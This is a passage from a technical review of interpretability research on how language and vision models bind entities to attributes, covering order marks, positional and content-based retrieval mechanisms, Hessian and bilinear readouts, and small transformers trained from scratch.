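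This result shows that models compute the marks even when there is nothing to bind. The marks could still play a role when there is something to bind, and the steering experiments indicate that the role is a large one. A model could number things as it reads and use the numbers only when a question requires them. The test with unrelated items was also only correlational, and its recordings come from the question, so they do not show how the marks in the list arise, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

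A sharper test would use passages in which order and assignment disagree. A text could say that Alice and Bob live in Thailand and France, but in the reverse order, so that "France" is the second country but belongs to the first person. If its mark matched Alice's, the mark would encode binding, and if it matched Bob's, it would encode order. None of the tasks described so far contains such a case. Dai and colleagues varied the number of objects per box and found that an object's value tended to be closer to its own box's value than to other boxes' values. But the objects in earlier boxes always came earlier in the text, so a rescaled measure of order would produce the same pattern.

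Feng and Steinhardt's interventions cannot determine whether Δ encodes only order either, because exchanging order marks and exchanging assignment marks would have the same effect on their passages. The interventions do show that Δ has a causal role, since changing it changes the model's answers about who lives where.

### Position, name and pointer

If the marks lie along a line, those in the middle of a long list should be hard to tell apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that models use two other ways of finding an answer in addition to order.

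A model might be given a list that includes "Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. The *positional* mechanism finds the place of Tim's group in the list and retrieves the drink or food from that place. The *lexical* mechanism uses the name "Tim" to retrieve the item that goes with it. The *reflexive* mechanism first obtains a pointer to the word "tea" and then follows it to that word in the text.

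All three give the same answer in ordinary use, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts to tell them apart. The original text lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about what Tim loves. The second text lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about what Ann loves. They ran the model on both texts. At the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, they copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first. The model's answer then showed what the copied activation had specified.

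| What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second place in the list | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that changes the answer | tea |

The third row has another possible explanation. "Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the copied activation might already contain it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not occur in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" and used position instead. When they copied the activation one layer later, the model did give the second text's answer. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer that works only if the original text contains the word.

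The reflexive mechanism solves a problem that comes from reading left to right. The token "tea" can take in information about "Tim" because "Tim" comes first, so when asked about Tim, the model can look for a token that contains his name. But "Tim" cannot take in information about "tea", so when asked who loves tea, the model has to fetch a pointer to "Tim" from "tea" and then follow it.

In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answers almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of them. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one that position indicated, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed precisely to single items. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger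 when the answer was the first, as the left-to-right constraint would suggest.

The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. As the list grew from 3 groups to 20, position became less reliable for groups in the middle. Padding the shorter lists with filler to make all the texts equally long hardly changed the results. Classifiers trained to read a group's place from the activations easily told the first and last groups apart but confused those in the middle. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model cannot distinguish marks that are close together. The confusion in the middle also explains why their passages, which had only two pairs and therefore no middle, gave such clean results.

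### How well the three mechanisms predict the answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i in the list:

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] 1{i = i_R}

The copied activation specifies group i_P by position, i_L by name and i_R by pointer. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to a single group. The weights w and the width σ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

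The data were 8,000 distributions over the possible answers, one for each combination of the three indices. Each distribution was an average over 150 interventions. The researchers used 70% of the data to fit the formula and divided the rest between validation and testing. They measured fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap.

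| Prediction for Gemma-2-2b | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
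| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress the comparison between the full formula, at about 0.95, and exact position alone, at 0.44. Exact position does worse even than equal probabilities, because it puts all its weight on one group and is often slightly off. Blurring the position closes much of this gap. A bell curve around the right place averages about 0.76 without the lexical and reflexive terms, which account for the rest. Each of those terms matters mainly for the answers it can reach.

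These figures also come from texts in which the mechanisms conflict, so they do not measure how often the model makes mistakes. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently chose the group that both mechanisms indicated.

### Why averaging by order misses two of the three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole activations and did not compute mean differences by order. We therefore have to use the algebra of averages to infer what such a difference would contain, though the inference is short.

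In both the lexical and the reflexive mechanism, a later word carries information about an earlier one in its group. For example, "France" would carry a copy of its resident's vector along with the country's vector and the mark. When the names are random, these copies cancel out in a contrast by pair index, as the countries' vectors do.

For example, let an activation have three coordinates, for the country, the mark and the resident. France is 2 and Thailand −2, the mark is −1 for the first country and 1 for the second, and Alice is 3 and Bob −3. When Alice lives in France and comes first, the activation at "France" is (2, −1, 3). Averaged over both orders of the names and both orders of the countries, the first country has the mean (0, −1, 0) and the second has (0, 1, 0). Their difference is (0, 2, 0), which contains only the mark. It omits the resident coordinate, even though that coordinate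 changes by 6 between residents, three times the distance between the marks, and identifies the resident without a comparison of marks.

If the copied information were stronger in the second pair than in the first, the difference could include a constant trace of it, but that trace would not depend on who lives in France.

Random contents have the same effect at the last token of the question. Grouping these activations by the right answer's position in the list and averaging each group would recover the positional signal and average out the names and pointers. Grouping them by the name in the question instead would give an ordinary class average, which would recover the lexical signal for that name. It would still not reveal where Alice lives, because the model has to match her name against the list to get that answer.

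LLaMA-30b could have been using copied names that Feng and Steinhardt's average missed. Replacing single activations would not have revealed this. A copy of Carol's name in the activation at "Japan" matches nobody in a passage about Alice and Bob, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a model relies on position when a name or pointer has no match. Exchanging the marks gives better evidence because it leaves any copied names in place, so "France" would have the mark that matches Bob but still contain a copy of Alice's name. If the model had relied heavily on the copies, it would often have kept its original answers. Its accuracy fell to 0.00 and 0.03, so the marks must have outweighed any copies in two-pair passages. The same exchange would probably reverse far fewer answers in the middle of a list of 20.

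Finding the copied information requires sorting by resident while holding the place constant, or swapping the names in otherwise identical passages. Either method gives a separate vector for each name, so an experiment on new names would need new vectors. A single Δ can work for every name and country only because the marks do not depend on the name or the country.

### Newer models

Feng and Steinhardt, Dai and colleagues, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied models that apply RoPE identically in every layer. Many newer models vary how they encode position from layer to layer. Some, for example, use RoPE in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and omit it from layers that attend to the whole text. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test on 22 open-weight models of both kinds, with 20 entities per text, 29 tasks and 1,000 samples per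 task.

Of the three mechanisms, position accounted for the largest share of classified answers in all 13 models with uniform RoPE, including Qwen-3. In all nine models with varying encodings, including Gemma-3 and Gemma-4, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Position accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5-72B, but only 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

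The two groups differ less at their boundary than at these extremes. Enouen and Galhotra report the ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds combined. It was at least 0.59 in every uniform model and at most 0.53 in every other model, or positional shares of about 37% and 35%. So even in some of the older designs, most of the answers came from mechanisms that depend on content.

The models also differ in training data and size, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three models of 665 million parameters with the same training settings. On a task about objects in boxes, position determined 17.6% of the answers with uniform RoPE and 19.4% when half the layers attended only to nearby tokens. Also removing positional encoding from the other half lowered the figure to 10.0% and raised the lexical share to 68.6%. After further training on longer texts, the three positional shares were 15.9%,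 16.2% and 9.5%. The drop comes from the missing positional encoding, not the shorter attention span. However, the lexical mechanism was the most common in all three models, partly because this task favours it. Linear probe measurements suggest that models without positional encoding in those layers form weaker representations of order.

Training data can also affect how models bind objects to their properties. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), which tested binding with up to eight objects, models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while those also trained on images mainly matched content. Li and Webb report in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) that data diversity determines whether binding vectors emerge in models trained from scratch.

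Enouen and Galhotra copied whole activations, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, so their results do not show whether adding Δ still reverses the answers in a model such as Gemma-4. It may well reverse them when there are only two pairs, where order is easy to represent. For long lists, a vector averaged by order would capture the mechanism behind about a fifth of the classified answers in the smallest Gemma-4 and about two-thirds in Qwen2.5-72B.

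## Decoding experiments: reading binding from pairs of tokens

Class averages can still help find binding if another method does the pairing. Feng and colleagues built a system that reads the facts of a passage from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The system uses averages over attribute classes to find which names, countries, foods and jobs the passage mentions, then uses a bilinear readout to determine which of them belong together.

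### Finding the values, then pairing them

Each passage describes two people and gives a country, a food and a job for each, so there are six facts to recover. The names come from a list of 60, the countries from 16, the foods from 41 and the jobs from 14.

Feng and colleagues built a probe for countries by averaging the layer-20 activations for each country over passages made from a simple template, then subtracting the mean of all 16 averages. The difference between any two of the resulting vectors is an attribute contrast. The probe takes the dot product of a new activation with each vector and outputs the country with the largest product, or no country if every product is below a threshold. They built probes for names, foods and jobs the same way. On new passages from the template, each of the four probes found exactly the right set of values at least 99% of the time.

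These probes do not show which country, food or job belongs to which person. To determine that, the system computes a similarity between each value it has found and each name, and assigns the value to the most similar name. This works only if the similarity is high for bound tokens and low for unbound ones.

### Deriving the similarity from the model's answers

One could train a bilinear readout on pairs labelled "bound" and "unbound". Feng and colleagues point out that such a readout can capture only the variation in binding vectors that occurs in the training passages. They therefore used the model's own answers, as outlined earlier. In full, the steps were:

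1. They started from the averaged difference between the two marks, Δ_E for names and Δ_A for countries.
2. In a passage with two pairs, they added half of each difference to the first pair's activations and subtracted half from the second pair's, which gave both pairs the same mark and left the model guessing.
3. They added a small vector x to the first name's activation and −x to the second's, and likewise y and −y to the countries' activations.
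4. They measured F(x, y), the probability of the correct answer, averaged over questions about both people and over 20 passages. The matrix of second derivatives H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, part of what mathematicians call the Hessian, shows how the effect of each coordinate of x depends on each coordinate of y.
5. From a singular value decomposition of H, they kept the top 50 pairs of directions, each with one direction for names and one for countries.

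The two-coordinate example shows why the method needs a second derivative. With the marks removed, "Alice" is (1, 0), "Bob" is (−1, 0), "France" is (2, 0) and "Thailand" is (−2, 0). Let x be (0, s) and y be (0, t). If t is zero, the names have different marks but the countries do not, so the model still can't match them and F stays at 0.5. The same is true if s is zero. If s and t have the same sign, "Alice" matches "France" and F rises. If they have opposite signs, "Alice" matches "Thailand" and F falls. For small changes, F is about 0.5 + c·s·t for some positive c. Both first derivatives are zero at the starting point, and H has c in its bottom-right entry. Its other entries are zero because changes to the first coordinate, which distinguishes the people and the countries, don't affect the pairing.

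Tulu's activations have 5,120 coordinates, so H has about 26 million entries. To keep the calculation manageable, Feng and colleagues used the same x and y in every layer, scaled to the typical size of each layer's activations.

The final similarity between tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

where the columns of U are the 50 directions for names and S contains their singular values. It uses the directions for names on both tokens, which may seem odd when H also supplies directions for countries. The reason is that the model appears to read the mark on a name at around layer 15 and the mark on a country at around layer 30. Feng and colleagues suspect that the two marks are the same at layer 15 and change afterwards, so they compare both tokens at that layer. This is a hypothesis about the model, and the main support for it is that the readout works.

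### From two people to three

Feng and colleagues tested whether the 50 directions control binding before using them as a readout. In passages about three people and their countries, they swapped only the parts of two names' activations that lay in the subspace spanned by these directions. If the subspace contains the binding information and nothing else, the model's answers should swap those two people's countries and leave the third person's unchanged. Feng and colleagues asked about all three people in 200 passages and reported the lowest of the three accuracies.

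The top 50 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, were enough for all three possible exchanges, even though H came entirely from passages with two people. The third person's mark therefore played no part in estimating it. Random subspaces failed at every size, since any that were large enough to exchange the binding also exchanged the names.

Two other methods did worse. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace in which exchanges produce the intended answers. When trained on two-person passages, it found a subspace that exchanged the first and second person correctly but failed for the second and third. The second method used the plane spanned by differences between the average activations of the first, second and third names. Although this plane had the advantage of coming from three-person passages, the Hessian's directions were better at exchanging the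 second and third person. Average differences have the systematic errors mentioned earlier, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the marks may also vary somewhat between passages, which a plane through three averages would miss.

Even when marks can be exchanged successfully, the similarity may fail to read them. On a passage with three people, it grouped the first person's tokens correctly but did not clearly separate the second person's from the third's. Some of the 50 directions may be unrelated to binding. Exchanging activations along those directions does not change the answer, but they add noise to the similarity, which sums contributions from every direction. The subspace may also be missing some binding information. Feng and colleagues consider the readout too noisy for passages with more than two people.

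### How many facts the system recovers

For passages about two people, they tested the whole system on the template, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. The exact-match score is the share of passages for which the system recovers all six facts and adds no false ones. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of facts that are both proposed and true by the number that are either proposed or true.

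| Method | Exact match: template | Stories | Spanish | Jaccard: template | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Hessian subspace | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| DAS, 50 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Random, 50 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The 0.33 for random directions on the template is almost exactly what class averages can achieve without binding. Suppose the probes find every value but the system assigns all of them to Alice. Three of the six proposed facts are true, and three true facts about Bob are missing, so the index is 3 divided by 9, or 0.33. Assigning each value to one of the two people by coin toss gives an average of 0.36 and gets all six right in only one of 64 passages on average. The last three rows use the same class-mean probes,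 so the rise from 0.33 to 0.99 comes from comparing tokens.

The low exact-match scores on the stories are probably due mostly to errors in identifying the names, countries, jobs and foods, rather than errors in binding them. On the English stories, the probes found the right set of names in 99% of passages, countries in 92%, jobs in 88% and foods in 85%. If these errors are independent, all four sets are right in about 68% of passages, so perfect binding would give an exact match of about 0.68, compared with the observed 0.55. In Spanish, where the probe found the right set of foods in 58% of passages, the same calculation gives 0.35, compared with the observed 0.26.

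### Patches of the same object

A similar design works for images. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. Binding here means that two patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues, in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), trained probes to detect this relation from the activations of two patches, x and y. They used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects.

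The linear probe computes Wx + Wy + b, so it scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. Suppose a car patch scores 3 and a boat patch scores 1. Two car patches then score 6, two boat patches score 2, and a mixed pair scores 4. The mixed pair always falls halfway between the other two, so no threshold can put both same-object pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other. The quadratic probe instead computes a bilinear readout, xᵀWy + b.

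Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. A threshold on the distance between the two patches' activations reaches 77.16% accuracy. On DINOv2-Large, a vision model trained without labels, the quadratic probe reached 90.20% at layer 18. From the middle layers on, it beat every other probe that Li and colleagues tried, including the linear probe and one whose W could compare each coordinate only with itself. The relevant information must therefore be spread across combinations of coordinates.

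Accuracy depended on how the model was trained. It was 84.2% for a model trained to classify images and 82.9% for CLIP. For MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, it was 76.3%, less than four points above the accuracy of a constant answer.

Li and colleagues also made an image with two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers it increasingly separated one object from another, and in later layers it grouped all the cars together. So a researcher who looked only at the last layers would conclude that the model cannot distinguish identical objects, although its middle layers do.

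In an image with four copies of the same car, Li and colleagues subtracted the activation of each patch of one car from that of the corresponding patch in each of the others. Most of the content cancels because the cars look the same. The remaining differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, so each car seems to have a fairly consistent mark across its patches. But the cars also occupy different places, and Li and colleagues prove that two identical patches would have identical activations if the model received no information about position. The clusters might therefore reflect where each car is, whether or not the model also marks each object separately. Position also became harder to decode at around layer 21, which fits the later merging of identical cars.

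### Reading an index from one token

The previous two studies needed pairs of tokens, but a linear readout of one token can recover binding when the labels are chosen differently. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) showed this in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. Their passages describe three entities with four attributes each. For example, one passage is about a boot, a radio and a chair, and names a country that manufactured each item, one that designed it, one that imports it and one that bans it. Each country has two labels, an entity index from 1 to 3 and a relation index from 1 to 4. If Japan manufactured the radio, "Japan" has entity index 2 and relation index 1.

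Dai and colleagues generated 1,000 passages in each of five domains, such as products, cities and jobs, and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them as short stories. They recorded the layer-15 activations at the attributes' names in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. To predict the entity index and the relation index, they used partial least squares, a linear regression on the few directions along which activations and labels vary together most strongly. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the activations along the top two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with the entity index increasing in one direction and the relation index in another. They call each position in the grid a cell.

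The theory of class averages predicts that this should work if the activation at an attribute's name is

Z = f(a) + b(e) + c(r) + noise

where e is the entity index and r is the relation index. Sorting by index leaves the two marks, just as it left Δ in the contrast by pair index, so a linear probe can read them. If b(e) and c(r) each increase along a line, the 12 class means form a grid. No interaction term is necessary.

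The labels are indices, so the readout shows only that "Japan" belongs to the second entity. Someone still has to look up that the second entity is the radio. Identifying what Japan manufactured therefore requires a pair of tokens, but the researcher has done part of the comparison in advance by numbering the entities.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the entity index merely counts the preceding attributes by using passages that switch between entities. One passage says where a window, a glass and a keyboard were made, then returns to the window to say where it was designed, so the fourth country belongs to the first object. The regression still predicted the indices well, and a projection fitted to one arrangement largely worked on another. The researchers also changed the order of the attributes for the second and third entities while keeping the original relation indices. Projections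 transferred between the shuffled and original passages with an R² of about 0.8, explaining about 80% of the variation in the indices. So the indices do not simply record the order of the attributes in the text, although they still follow the order in which the passage introduced the entities and relations.

The relation index also partly reflects meaning. When a passage said that Bob works as a coach, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, the two disliked jobs had similar activations within the subspace. If the index only counted relations, "hates" and "dislikes" would have been two unrelated steps.

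The evidence that one representation serves all five domains is weaker. A projection fitted to one domain often failed in another. Dai and colleagues corrected for this by adding a translation vector, the difference between the two domains' average activations for the same cell. Because each cell has its own vector, this moves every cell's average in the new domain exactly onto the corresponding average in the old one. The average prediction would then improve even if the new domain's activations contained no indices. Dai and colleagues also tested the translation vectors on their own. For some pairs of domains, the vectors predicted the indices better than the untranslated activations did, and for others they did worse. Dai and colleagues accept that the vectors may contain some index information.

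To find out whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues moved activations within it:

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

Here W projects the activation h onto the grid's plane, p is the target point, and α sets how far h moves. The experiment used 10,000 points across the plane and was repeated on attributes from 50 passages. The questions were analogies. For a passage in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the question is "Perm is to Sean as what is to Jose?" The model has to infer the relation from the example, which makes it harder to answer by copying a phrase from the passage.

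The model gave "Berlin" its highest score when the activation at "Berlin" was in the cell for Jose and his current home, and the score fell smoothly as the activation moved away. A map of every attribute's scores divided the plane into regions that mostly matched the grid, although some cells were missing in some domains. Another test changed the question instead of the passage. Moving the activation at "Perm" by one relation index made the model favour the attribute in the next cell, and moving the activation at the queried name by one entity index had the corresponding effect. These results fit a mechanism in which the model takes one index from the example and the other from the name, then looks for the attribute that has both.

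Dai and colleagues also compared their readout with the Hessian's on passages that link two people's jobs to countries and the countries to genders. From the activation at "male" or "female", they predicted the right person in 95% of cases when the genders fitted stereotypes about the jobs and 94% when they did not. Both figures are higher than Feng and colleagues' averages. A short regression on index labels may therefore be enough for two-entity passages like these.

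### Detecting a match and assigning attributes

A probe that can detect whether two things match may still fail to identify which attribute goes where. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested the two abilities separately in 26 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector, using images of simple coloured shapes. In the Same/Different task, the readout must determine whether two images have the same arrangement, such as a circle to the left of a square, despite different colours. In the Binding task, it must pick, from several images containing the same shapes, the one with the same arrangement as a query image. The query and target share no colours, so matching colours cannot help.

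DINOv2 ViT-B/14 scored 74.6% on Same/Different and 30.2% on Binding. These scores are hard to compare directly because Same/Different has two possible answers and Binding has more. Comparing encoders is more informative, since five scored exactly 75.0% on Same/Different but from 22.4% (MoCo v3) to 44.6% (Barlow Twins) on Binding. How well a model detects that two arrangements differ evidently does not determine how well it can identify the right one.

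DINOv2-Large appears in both this study and Li and colleagues' study. A readout of its patch activations identified whether two patches belonged to the same object with 90.2% accuracy, but the model scored only 23.8% on Binding. The tasks use different images and readouts, so the gap does not measure how much information is missing. They also require different information, since knowing that two patches belong to one object is not enough to tell whether the object is a circle or is on the left. To assign attributes, a readout would have to combine the grouping with information about shape and position.

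Chung and Kim also tried to recover the assignment from the encoders' outputs by comparing images using cosine similarity, their nearest neighbours, and the main directions of variation in their neighbourhood. The last two did no better than cosine similarity and often did worse, even for the best encoders. Models near chance gave high similarity to both the correct image and the wrong ones. This suggests that the arrangement is not easy to read from the embeddings, but none of these methods is a bilinear readout trained on patches. Caution is also warranted because Kang and colleagues found that CLIP's separate patch vectors contained pairings that the single vector for the whole image did not.

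Summary statistics of how evenly the embeddings spread in all directions across a whole dataset also had almost no correlation with Binding scores (r = 0.10 and 0.11). Binding scores correlated much more strongly with a measure of how many independent ways the output changes when the input changes slightly (r = 0.69). This contrast makes sense because a network can spread its outputs evenly even if they change very little when two shapes swap places.

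### Could the probe be doing the binding?

Bilinear readouts can find relations that linear ones miss, but a trained bilinear probe can also compare separate facts in two activations even if the network never does. Suppose each patch's activation records only where the patch is. A probe could learn to give high scores to neighbouring patches, and since neighbours often belong to the same object, it would appear to detect objects. In text, a probe could match the first name mentioned with the first country mentioned by comparing a count of names with a count of countries.

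Li and colleagues' best control for position is a comparison between models. The same kind of probe, trained on the same images divided into the same patches, did well on DINOv2 but poorly on MAE. MAE also receives the position of each patch, so if the probe could construct the answer from position alone, it should probably have done better on MAE. This argument assumes that position is about equally easy to read in both models.

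Li and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, the dot product, and the query and key matrices that the model uses in the next attention layer, all of which are simpler comparisons with almost nothing to train. The quadratic probe outperformed all of them, so plain similarity does not explain its accuracy. But this does not answer the objection that the probe computes the relation itself, because a more flexible probe would also do better in that case. In the middle layers, the model's attention weights correlated only modestly with the probe's scores (0.16 to 0.20 in the examples they give), though attention has many functions besides binding.

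Li and colleagues tested whether the model depends on binding information. They used the probe's directions to isolate a "binding" part of each activation in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, shuffled this part among the patches of an image, and then retrained a simple readout to outline objects. The score is the percentage overlap between predicted and true outlines. The loss in the last column measures how badly the model does on its original training task.

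| Change to the binding part | Overlap by type of object | Overlap by individual object | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half the patches shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All patches shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Replaced by the true object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Shuffling damaged the outlines of individual objects more than those of object types, and supplying the true grouping improved only the outlines of individual objects. This is the expected pattern if the directions carry information about which object a patch belongs to. However, shuffling other informative directions might also have raised the loss, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that binding causes the better outlines.

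Dai and colleagues' readout is less open to the objection, because a linear function of one activation cannot compare two tokens. A regression can still fit accidental patterns when activations have 4,096 coordinates, so they repeated theirs with random indices as a baseline. They also found that disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect on the answers.

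The Hessian method avoids the objection most directly because it does not train a classifier on labelled pairs. If the model ignores a direction, moving an activation along it leaves the answers unchanged, and H is zero there. A researcher could still lose this advantage when turning H into a similarity, but the readout has no weights to fit. Training can go wrong, as it did with DAS. Gradient descent found directions that exchanged two people's countries correctly, but when Feng and colleagues used the same directions to pair tokens, the result was no better than guessing.

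None of this rules out a readout that depends on order. Feng and colleagues tested this with passages that list the countries in a different order from the people who live in them, a case the earlier intervention studies didn't include. In one passage, Alice and Bob are friends, the latter lives in Germany, and the former lives in France, so the first country goes with the second person. The Hessian readout got 44% of these passages completely right, whereas assigning each country at random would get 25% and relying only on order would get none.

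In 78% of the failures, or about 44% of all passages, the readout assigned both countries to the same person. So it followed order completely in at most 12% of passages. When Feng and colleagues required the countries to go to different people, accuracy rose to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the subspace contains both the order and the actual assignment. The mixture may come from the model itself. On a similar passage, "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", Tulu tended to answer that both the first and the second person were called Alice.

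## Small models trained from scratch: what the contrasts miss when the code is known

Nobody knows exactly how Tulu or DINOv2 stores binding, so researchers can check a readout of these networks only against the model's behaviour or human labels. If they train a very small network on an artificial task, they can work out what each part does and then test whether a given contrast would have found the code the network uses. The results show which codes training can produce, but a large language model trained on ordinary text may use a different one.

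### An address made by addition

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines a transformer with two attention layers and no other processing steps. A member of the project describes the experiments in detail in *Investigating Relational Composition*. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma, roughly "Alice lives-in Paris,". The prompt ends with a relation, an entity and a question mark, and the network must supply the value. The question puts the relation before the entity so that the network cannot succeed just by continuing a pattern it has already seen. After training on 16 million examples, the network answered every test question correctly.

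The network collects each fact at its comma. One attention head in the first layer copies the value there, and another copies the entity and the relation, which together form an *address*. Linear probes read the value with 100% accuracy from the first head's output and 0% from the second's. They read the entity, the relation and the combination of the two from the second head's output, each with 100% accuracy. The second head also writes the requested entity and relation at the question mark. The second layer then compares the requested address with the address at every comma and retrieves the value from the best match, which was the right comma in every test prompt.

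To find out how the network builds an address, the project averaged the address head's output for each of the 1,000 entity–relation pairs and fitted a sum:

address(e, r) ≈ μ + u(e) + v(r)

Here μ is the overall mean, u(e) is a vector for the entity, and v(r) is a vector for the relation. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance among the averages, and the worst-fitting pair had a cosine of 0.992 with its prediction. That leaves at most 0.2% of the variance for an interaction term, so it would typically be less than a twentieth as long as the main effects combined.

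When the project gave another fact's comma an address that matched the question, the network's output was split between the right value and the other fact's value. When the project also corrupted the original address, the output switched to the other fact's value. The difference between the two values' scores went from 24.46 in favour of the right value to 24.49 in favour of the other.

After the first layer, the activation at a comma is roughly μ + u(e) + v(r) + f(a), where f(a) is the vector for the value. This is the copied-resident code from the theory sections with a relation added. With balanced data, the attribute contrast is f(Paris) − f(London), and the difference of differences is close to zero. Grouping the commas by list position averages the addresses away. Yet the activation at a single comma contains the whole fact, and linear probes can read every part of it.

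### Naming a combination without an interaction term

A linear probe can identify any of 1,000 combinations even though no combination has a direction of its own. The probe computes a score for each combination and picks the highest. Each score can be the sum of one score for the entity and one for the relation. Both are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, so their total is too, and the probe remains linear. The correct combination gets the highest total because its entity and relation each score highest.

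For example, let the first coordinate be 1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and the second be 1 for "lives in" and −1 for "works in". The score for each combination is the dot product of the activation with that combination's coordinates.

| Activation | Score: Alice lives in | Alice works in | Bob lives in | Bob works in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in: (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Alice works in: (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
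| Bob lives in: (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bob works in: (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The right combination always scores highest. A line can separate any one corner of the square from the other three, which is enough to name a combination, even though no line can separate the XOR classes on these four points. Class averages can also pick out a single corner. The mean of "Alice lives in" minus the mean of the other three combinations is (4/3, 4/3), and only "Alice lives in" has a positive projection onto it.

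The table also shows how the second layer can find the right fact with a dot product. If a row is the address in the question and a column is the address at a comma, a fact that matches in both respects scores 2, and a fact that matches in only one scores 0.

Perfect decoding of the combination does not distinguish an additive code from a conjunctive one, because a network that gave each of the 1,000 pairs an unrelated vector could also score 100%. The evidence for an additive code comes from fitting the activations as a sum.

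Another way to tell the two codes apart is to train a probe on some combinations and test it on the rest. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) analyzes an additive code in which k concepts each have two values and the concepts' vectors are perpendicular. It proves that a linear readout trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy on k + 1 well-chosen combinations recovers every value on all 2ᵏ. In the table, training on three combinations is enough to get the fourth right. With ten concepts, 11 of the 1,024 combinations would be enough. If each combination had its own unrelated vector, the readout would have no basis for handling combinations left out of training.

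### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

All these probes need labels. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) searches for recurring directions without them. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which has two parts. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds constants and sets most of the results to zero. The numbers it produces are called *latents*. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its latent:

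x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts both parts to make x̂ close to the original activation x while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one concept. In the BatchTopK version, the encoder keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations. The researcher sets k, the average number of latents kept per activation, but a complicated activation can use more. On GPT-2 Small, the number used per activation ranged from one to over 80.

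The project behind the address network trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents and k = 8. Their reconstructions explained 99.7% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, and the network still answered every question when it ran on them. The reconstructions must therefore have preserved the address, but it was spread over several latents.

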